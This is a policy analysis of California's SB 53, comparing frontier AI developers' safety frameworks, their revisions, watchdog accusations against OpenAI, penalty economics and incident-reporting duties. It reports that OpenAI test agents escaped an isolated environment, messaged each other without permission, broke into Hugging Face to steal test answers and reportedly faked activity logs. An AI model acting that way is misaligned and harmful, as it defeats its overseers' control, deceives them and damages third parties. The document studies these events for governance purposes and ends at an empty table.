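Anthropic's early experience shows that a precise promise can make a developer's shortfalls visible even with no legal penalty, and that the developer can then loosen the promise. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed its shortfalls, which are still on its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, a miss that an outsider could have spotted. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out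 a model's full abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, because the company did not know how to predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, improved its tracking of compliance and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

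Voluntary disclosure was also unreliable across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023 and rose to 58 in 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit reports. It fell to about 40 in 2025, when xAI scored 14. The researchers had changed the criteria, which may explain part of the fall. Many of the criteria also concern training data and computing power, which SB 53's frameworks need not cover. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information that they had previously disclosed voluntarily.

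### Five frameworks compared

The five best-known American developers now publish safety frameworks that look alike. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May. xAI, now part of SpaceX, put its current framework (2026) into effect on 30 June. Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, but its row describes its better-known voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

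| | Thresholds | What follows | Exceptions and qualifications | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers, described in words, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; none for manipulation | No release if OpenAI judges the remaining risk unacceptable | "Holistic judgment" decides whether a model has reached a tier | Yearly assessment; changes published within 30 days |
| Anthropic | Capabilities described in words, one tied to a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Public risk reports; Anthropic stays free to pause even where the policy does not require it | An appendix on commitments related to competitors | Public log; nine versions by July 2026 |
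| Google DeepMind | "Critical" and lower "tracked" levels, described in words | Safeguards, then a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable | Other companies' safeguards count in that judgment | Periodic review |
| Meta | Three levels, based on how far a model contributes to listed threats | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" | Security for the riskiest models only as far as "commercially practicable" | Yearly review |
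| xAI | Refers to risk tiers but lists none | Release only if xAI finds the risk acceptable | xAI may change its approach to make improvements | Periodic review |

Some of the thresholds are described so specifically that if a company's own tests showed the ability, its managers could hardly deny that the model had reached the threshold. Meta lists the automated and much cheaper discovery of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's third tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

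Other thresholds depend on adjectives. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but its framework does not give them. Google's lower and higher levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". The framework does not explain the difference, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

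The consequences of finding a dangerous ability also depend on the company's judgment. All four frameworks that set conditions for release call for safeguards, then allow release once the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. Meta at least names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who decide. The GovAI reviewer criticised Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

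On paper, Meta makes a weaker security promise for more dangerous models. It promises protections to prevent the theft of a "high" risk model's weights, but promises them for a "critical" risk model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Google's exceptions could matter more. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers what rival models can already do and how well their makers protect them. It can accept less security than it recommends if other developers apply the same level to similar models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy it still uses, similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

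Google's reasoning makes sense for a single release. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help with few safeguards, holding back Google's model protects few people. But when several companies reason this way, each release with weak safeguards gives the others grounds to loosen their own, so protection can fall even while every company keeps its promises.

### One document for the law and another for the public

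Two of the five companies keep their legal framework separate from the policy they are known for. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said it would use the document to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

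OpenAI did the same in May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. Its Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under the California act and a public summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

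OpenAI's legal framework only partly overlaps with its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal framework covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. On cyberattacks, the legal framework's third tier closely follows the wording of the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but the legal framework attaches no particular safeguard to the third tier and lets OpenAI judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

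OpenAI's system cards follow its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as Critical for cyber capabilities. Forlini found no tiers from the legal framework in the cards for that model or for GPT-5.6, and the Midas Project alleges that this omission was unlawful. Readers checking whether OpenAI kept its binding promise must therefore rely on results organised around the voluntary policy.

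This arrangement fits the model of incentives well, because the voluntary policy earns trust and the legal document carries the penalty. One argument for having two documents is that a company with only one might let its lawyers delete every ambition it could fail to meet. But Wiener had presented SB 53 as a way to make companies' voluntary commitments binding, and a company that writes a separate document for the law can leave its best-known commitments voluntary. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to voluntary policies, though a company that openly changes its mind has not necessarily misled anyone.

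Google does not appear to have split its framework. The GovAI reviewer, who had earlier argued that separate documents were unnecessary, welcomed this. Google's example suggests that a company can keep one policy for both purposes. Using a single policy may also help explain why Google's contains so many qualifications.

### What companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic's policy has changed most visibly. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The same version narrowed a security standard. The standard had already excluded protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first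 model to which it applied the standard.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own plans and has an appendix for commitments related to competitors. It adds two kinds of publication: "roadmaps" with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause development even if the policy did not require it. The original policy had aimed to settle in advance when the company would have to stop.

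GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged the roadmaps and risk reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It favored honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some later revisions added checks, including one at the end of April 2026 that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

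xAI made the clearest retreat from measurable limits. The framework that xAI (2025) published at the end of December 2025 set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The company allowed itself to release a model anyway if the expected benefits outweighed the risks that a particular test had identified.

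The MASK limit was not demanding, since it allowed a model to lie in almost half of cases. But outsiders could run the test themselves and check whether xAI had met the limit, which made it one of the most checkable promises in any company's framework. The version of 30 June 2026 contains neither limit and no longer names the tests. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and says that in making that judgment "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, uses the same words and then sets out three tiers, but xAI's framework contains no tiers.

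xAI also improved some parts of the framework in the June version. It dropped the exception for expected benefits and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security plans now account for insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whereas in the earlier framework xAI claimed only to stop a motivated non-state attacker.

Meta's April 2026 revision also relaxed some parts of its framework and added to others. Under the earlier version, Meta was to stop developing a model at the critical risk level and not to release one at the high level. The new labels are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta could already proceed once it had reduced the risk, so the change may make little difference in practice, but the default now favours continuing. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new section on loss of control and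 a series of reports with test results and the reasons for each release. Meta promised that these reports would also disclose known weaknesses in its testing.

Google mostly tightened its framework that month. It added the "tracked" levels to assess some risks before they became severe, and raised the security it recommends for models open to dangerous misuse. The higher standard includes background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and simulations of attacks by well-funded opponents.

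Legal penalties do not seem to explain most of the loosening. Anthropic weakened a policy that it had kept outside SB 53, so it was not avoiding the act's penalty. Google strengthened a document that probably does bind it. xAI fits the explanation better, because it removed two numerical limits six months after SB 53 made them enforceable. But it was also rewriting its framework to use the European code's terms, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company owned by SpaceX.

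Competition is a more likely cause of companies' loosened safety commitments than SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that any company that pauses loses ground to rivals that don't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the money at stake. On this view, companies would have loosened their commitments even without SB 53, and the act's weakness is that it did not stop them.

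### What the law added

SB 53 did produce new documents. Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and xAI wrote its December framework explicitly for the act. OpenAI's legal framework added tiers for loss of control that the Preparedness Framework lacked, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Meta now plans to send authorities summaries of the risk from internal use of its models. It also plans to let employees report concerns anonymously and receive updates on what happens next. Both plans closely follow duties in SB 53.

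It is harder to say how much of this California caused. The European code asks for similar documents, and OpenAI and xAI wrote their 2026 frameworks with both sets of rules in mind. Both frameworks cover harmful manipulation, which comes from the European code and is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks. European officials can also judge whether a framework is adequate, a power California lacks. Meta did not attribute its new reports to any law.

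Much of what SB 53 requires was already familiar to developers. Anthropic said its compliance framework was largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the more demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

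The main thing disclosure duties add is probably that a large developer can no longer stop publishing its safety framework. xAI could remove its numerical limits, but it had to keep a framework and publish the new version, so outsiders could compare the two and see what it had removed. Preserving this public record of companies' commitments is a real gain given how far voluntary disclosure fell in 2025, although companies can still weaken those commitments.

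### The case for flexible rules

Supporters of SB 53 can still argue that a fixed limit would soon have been wrong, which is the reasoning behind "trust but verify". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for the same reason. Singer and colleagues note that within about a year of the act's passage, previously hypothetical risks had been documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

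xAI's two frameworks show the speed of change. In December 2025 the company reported that its models were less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional, so it relied mainly on training them to refuse requests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with planning attacks, developing exploits and carrying them out, and it promised stricter testing, filters and monitoring. A statute that had copied the December approach would have been out of date by the summer.

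It is also difficult to measure whether a model has crossed a framework's threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. Instead of relying only on that judgment, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A rule requiring a test score might have produced a number with little connection to the danger, and a company might train its models to pass the test.

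These are good reasons not to write one test into a statute for years, but weaker reasons to let a company remove a limit without replacing it. If xAI had decided that MASK was a poor measure of honesty, it could have chosen a better test and a stricter pass mark. SB 53 allowed this, but it also allowed xAI to set no limit at all.

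## What happens when a developer departs from its own framework?

SB 53 lets a developer set weak rules for itself but requires it to follow them. The Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog that Johnston founded, has twice accused OpenAI of violating this duty. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. In September it alleged that three more releases lacked a risk assessment that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI says it complied with the law both times.

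### The first accusation: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule it out and chose to be cautious.

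A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks of a High model alongside the safeguards it should have. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and one that is also good at hacking might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. The safeguards entry does not mention autonomy, but the risk column warns that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

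OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. Its system card described a program that monitored employees' use of Codex only after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI argued that the standard did not apply. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

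In reply to the Midas Project, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The spokesperson added that the model had completed OpenAI's full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI based the autonomy finding on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework.

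Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI's is arguable. The table matches safeguards to risks, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy, so a reader could infer that the safeguard has no purpose for a model without autonomy. But the framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the claims a company might make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should have argued the point with evidence in a Safeguards Report, instead of treating it as a reason to skip the requirement.

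Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. One of its proxies was Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks on which the new model scored 77.3 percent and its predecessor 64 percent. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. This does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which would require the model to complete something like a whole cyberattack undirected. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking, since it applied the safeguards when it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills but assumed that the model lacked autonomy when it could not measure it well.

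The autonomy argument became harder to make for later models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

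Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level, which calls for a halt in development. Johnston thought they had plainly reached it but conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models had reached the level. It called the incident unprecedented, said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, and promised a technical report. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

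By July, OpenAI was no longer using the Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, but that document's legal status in February is less clear. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. Before then, its framework under the act was either the Preparedness Framework or another published document, unless it had none and was violating the duty to publish one. In the replies that Nolan reported in February, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that the document fell outside the law.

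Other developers have argued that a commitment did not cover a particular model. Gallagher describes how xAI published a limit on dishonesty in August 2025, set at 50 percent on a test, and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the case shows that even a numerical promise is hard to enforce if the company can decide which models it covers.

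Google had a similar dispute in February 2026, when it updated its Deep Think reasoning system. It had promised new evaluations after a material improvement in performance. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had run additional ones.

### The second accusation: missing risk tiers

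The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without giving a tier in any of these categories. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project complained mainly that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control.

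OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said it invested heavily in evaluating emerging risks and developing safeguards, and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. In a further statement, it repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explained how its practices aligned with specific regulatory requirements.

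That last point is a weak defence if it means the newer framework only describes OpenAI's practices. OpenAI named that document as its framework under the California act, so it must comply with it.

However, OpenAI does not clearly promise in the framework to publish a tier for every model. It says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises to record the results in a report on the model and to publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere. OpenAI could arguably keep these promises by assigning tiers internally and publishing only the findings behind them. For harmful manipulation, the framework doesn't define any tiers that OpenAI could have assigned.

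The complaint about loss of control is stronger because it does not depend on whether OpenAI had to publish a tier. According to its framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments made under its framework and give their results. OpenAI therefore broke the reporting duty if it assessed the risk and published no summary, and it probably broke its framework if it made no assessment.

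OpenAI's best answer would be that it published the assessment under other headings. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. The Preparedness Framework also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, which the legal framework treats as one possible source of loss of control. SB 53 requires a summary but doesn't specify a heading or format, so a court might accept these results.

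But they do not disclose which tier Astra reached. A model is in the second tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and in the third if monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. Officials would want to know which description OpenAI thought fitted its most capable model.

The first dispute therefore depends largely on ambiguous wording. The second depends more on what OpenAI assessed and whether its published results count as a summary, and the company's internal records could settle much of that.

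### What the Attorney General would have to prove

The Midas Project cannot sue over either accusation under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties. Gallagher also points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

The Attorney General would first have to show that OpenAI was a large frontier developer and that the model had passed the computing threshold. OpenAI's revenue makes its status easy to show, but the company holds the training records needed to prove that the model passed the threshold. The state would then have to prove one of the four kinds of violation in the penalty clause, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The February accusation fits failure to comply with a framework, and the September accusation fits both that and failure to publish a compliant document.

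The clause does not require proof that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to break its promise. In an ordinary civil case, the state would need to show that a breach was more likely than not. OpenAI's reading of its framework would make this harder in the first dispute, because the state would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company says no robust test for this exists, so a developer can benefit in court from failing to develop one.

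The act's good-faith exception covers only statements, not a failure to follow the framework. It would probably protect OpenAI's public statement that it was confident in its compliance, if the company had reasonable grounds for it. But if a court decided that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under the act in February and that it required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not require them would be no defence. That belief might still reduce the penalty, which depends on severity.

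A court would still have to decide how to read unclear wording in a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and treating frameworks the same way would encourage developers to write them clearly. But courts may hesitate to penalise a company under a rule that has two reasonable meanings.

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 the Attorney General had apparently not sued anyone under SB 53, though an investigation could still be under way. California's lawsuit of November 2026 relies on other laws. Until there is a ruling on SB 53, each developer can go on acting on its own interpretation of its framework.

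### How to count violations

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum total penalty depends on how a court counts them. If a court counted each release in the September accusation as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each of the four missing categories separately for each release, the maximum would be $12 million, or $9 million without harmful manipulation, which is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

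The number of releases is also open to argument. OpenAI might say that GPT-5.6 was not substantially different from its preview and so needed no new transparency report. The act exempts access a developer gives outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate a model, and that exemption might cover some previews.

Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the total much further, to as much as $100 million for a breach that lasted 100 days. California's legislature chose that method in a neighbouring law on AI-generated content, which sets a penalty of $5,000 per daily violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. SB 53 has no such provision, which suggests that legislators did not intend daily counting there.

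SB 53 and California's antitrust law both cap penalties at $1 million per violation, but the antitrust law gives courts more guidance on setting the amount. The factors in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* include the seriousness, number, persistence and duration of the violations, whereas SB 53 mentions only severity.

### The fine and the cost of delay

A developer that cannot meet a commitment in time may have to choose between delaying a release and risking a fine. The table below compares these costs for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and one with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly the rate Anthropic was reportedly approaching in early 2026. It rests on invented assumptions: a new model adds 5 percent to annual revenue, a delay loses that extra revenue for good, and the state has a 10 percent chance of detecting and proving one violation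 and winning the full $1 million fine.

| | $500 million revenue | $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Expected fine | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Revenue lost per day of delay | About $68,000 | About $2.7 million |
| Revenue lost in a two-week delay | About $960,000 | About $38 million |
| Delay that costs as much as the expected fine | About 35 hours | About 53 minutes |
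| Delay that costs as much as a certain $1 million fine | About 15 days | About 9 hours |

For the smaller company, a fine that was certain to be imposed would cost about as much as a two-week delay. The same delay would cost the larger company about 380 times the expected fine. Even if customers made up 90 percent of the lost spending later, the larger company would lose about $3.8 million. Mowshowitz wrote that if the fines were the only concern, he would not have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day, and the figures support that view for a company the size of the larger one.

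The number of violations affects the expected fine more than the assumed chance of enforcement does. If enforcement were certain, the expected fine would be ten times larger, but still far below the $38 million cost of the delay. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a breach lasting several months could cost more than the delay.

### Costs beyond the fine

A breach could cost a developer much more in lost business than in state fines. Business contracts often require a supplier to comply with the law, so a court ruling against a developer might allow some customers to renegotiate or leave. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, losing customers who provide just 0.1 percent of it would cost $20 million a year, 20 times the maximum fine for one violation. An unproven accusation gives customers much weaker grounds to act, so this pressure also depends partly on enforcement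 by the Attorney General.

Investors could matter even more. Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI, so a fall of 0.1 percent would reduce its value by $730 million. But investors may also punish a company for releasing its models later than its rivals, which could encourage it to break the commitment.

The law's clearest effect on reputation so far is that critics can accuse a company of breaking the law, which Mowshowitz thinks is much easier to explain than a breach of a voluntary policy. The February accusation drew national press coverage and led OpenAI to defend its wording in public. There is little sign that it changed the company's releases, and the second accusation concerns alleged omissions that came after the first.

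A court might treat a breach as more severe if the developer has violated the law before, but SB 53 does not raise the maximum fine for repeated violations, as New York's law will. If a New York court counted three similar violations after January 2027, the maximum would be $7 million in total, compared with $3 million in California. An order to withdraw a model until the developer had met its commitments would be a far greater threat, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

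These burdens also fall unevenly on developers. Mowshowitz observed that the February case would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them. The Midas Project built much of its argument from OpenAI's own framework and system card, so it would have had less evidence against a company that had promised or disclosed less. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also weaken it before the release to avoid choosing between a delay and a fine.

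## Do the reporting duties reach the incidents that matter?

The Midas Project based its accusations on documents that OpenAI had published. When something goes wrong inside a company, the company may publish nothing about it, so SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The best-known incident of the act's first year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's emergency office concluded that the act did not require a report.

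### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested how well several of its own models could attack software. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet. They worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. Agents that were stuck on the test left the environment, shared information with one another without permission and looked for answers on other companies' systems. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of this activity.

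The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. KQED reported that Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected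 it to the breach. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in. The Attorney General's complaint differs on the sequence. In its account, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Security staff opened an investigation, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' messages.

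### Applying California's definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event qualifies if it fits any one of them. The list also covers unreleased models that pass the computing threshold. The research model very probably passed it, given its size.

One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it "results in death or bodily injury". OpenAI's account of the breach describes no theft of weights, and no injury is known. The breach therefore falls outside this category.

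Another covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct closely matches part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On the most natural reading, such a risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs, and nothing published about Hugging Face's losses suggests anything near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm counts if it came from the same danger. That reading would make many minor cyberattacks by models reportable, which is hard to reconcile with how narrowly the legislature drafted the rest of the list.

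The breach comes closest to the category "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, so the breach falls outside this category only because it injured nobody. Even an extensive attack on a software company will rarely injure anyone. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's systems and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

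An earlier version of SB 53 would very probably have covered the breach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version also counted loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's losses should have been enough, because responding to a break-in and replacing stolen credentials costs money. That version also covered any unauthorised access to weights, whether or not it caused harm.

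In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. That is accurate for stolen weights. But the loss-of-control category already required harm, and the amendment narrowed it by no longer counting financial damage.

### The deception category

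The last category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the company relies on. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The July 2025 version did not include the condition about risk.

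There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reported that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers might also count as deceiving the developer. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but the state would have to show that they used deception to do it.

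Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies is also open to argument. OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at attacking software, not to find out whether models would deceive the company, which favours requiring a report. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test run with reduced safeguards encourages a model to get around controls.

The act gives no baseline for measuring an increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Those statements would help a prosecutor, but a dangerous action falls far short of causing 50 deaths.

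LawAI concluded that the breach might meet one or more of these conditions, but that it was far less clear whether it met them all. The Attorney General could reasonably argue that the breach falls under this category, and a company could reasonably disagree. The company decides first whether to report, so it can resolve the doubt in its own favour.

### The state's view and Wiener's response

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the act was not supposed to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a fair reason to leave out a stolen laptop or an ordinary data breach, but a weaker one for leaving out an incident in which a company's own models escaped a test and attacked someone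 else.

Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", and referred to that bill's "multiple state pathways". A spokesperson for Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

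Wiener also wrote SB 53, and his office had described its reporting duty more broadly than the final text supports. The office's press release on the California State Senate website listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report within 15 days. The Hugging Face breach involved a loss of control and, arguably, a major cyberattack, so anyone who relied on the press release would have expected OpenAI to report it.

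### Whether another law would have required a report

Wiener's claim about SB 1047 is plausible. The bill would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm never occurred. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The incident could involve a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, and the Hugging Face breach fits both descriptions. OpenAI might have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it.

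New York's original RAISE Act would have left less room for that argument. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* describes the Act's test as evidence of "an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI came close to conceding such a risk when it called the breach a warning shot. The 2026 amendments replaced that test before it took effect. The New York State Senate's amended text uses the same four categories as California, including the requirements of death or injury.

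Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force in July. Illinois modelled most of its act on the other two, so its act probably would not have covered the breach either.

| Law or draft | Most relevant trigger | Deadline | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
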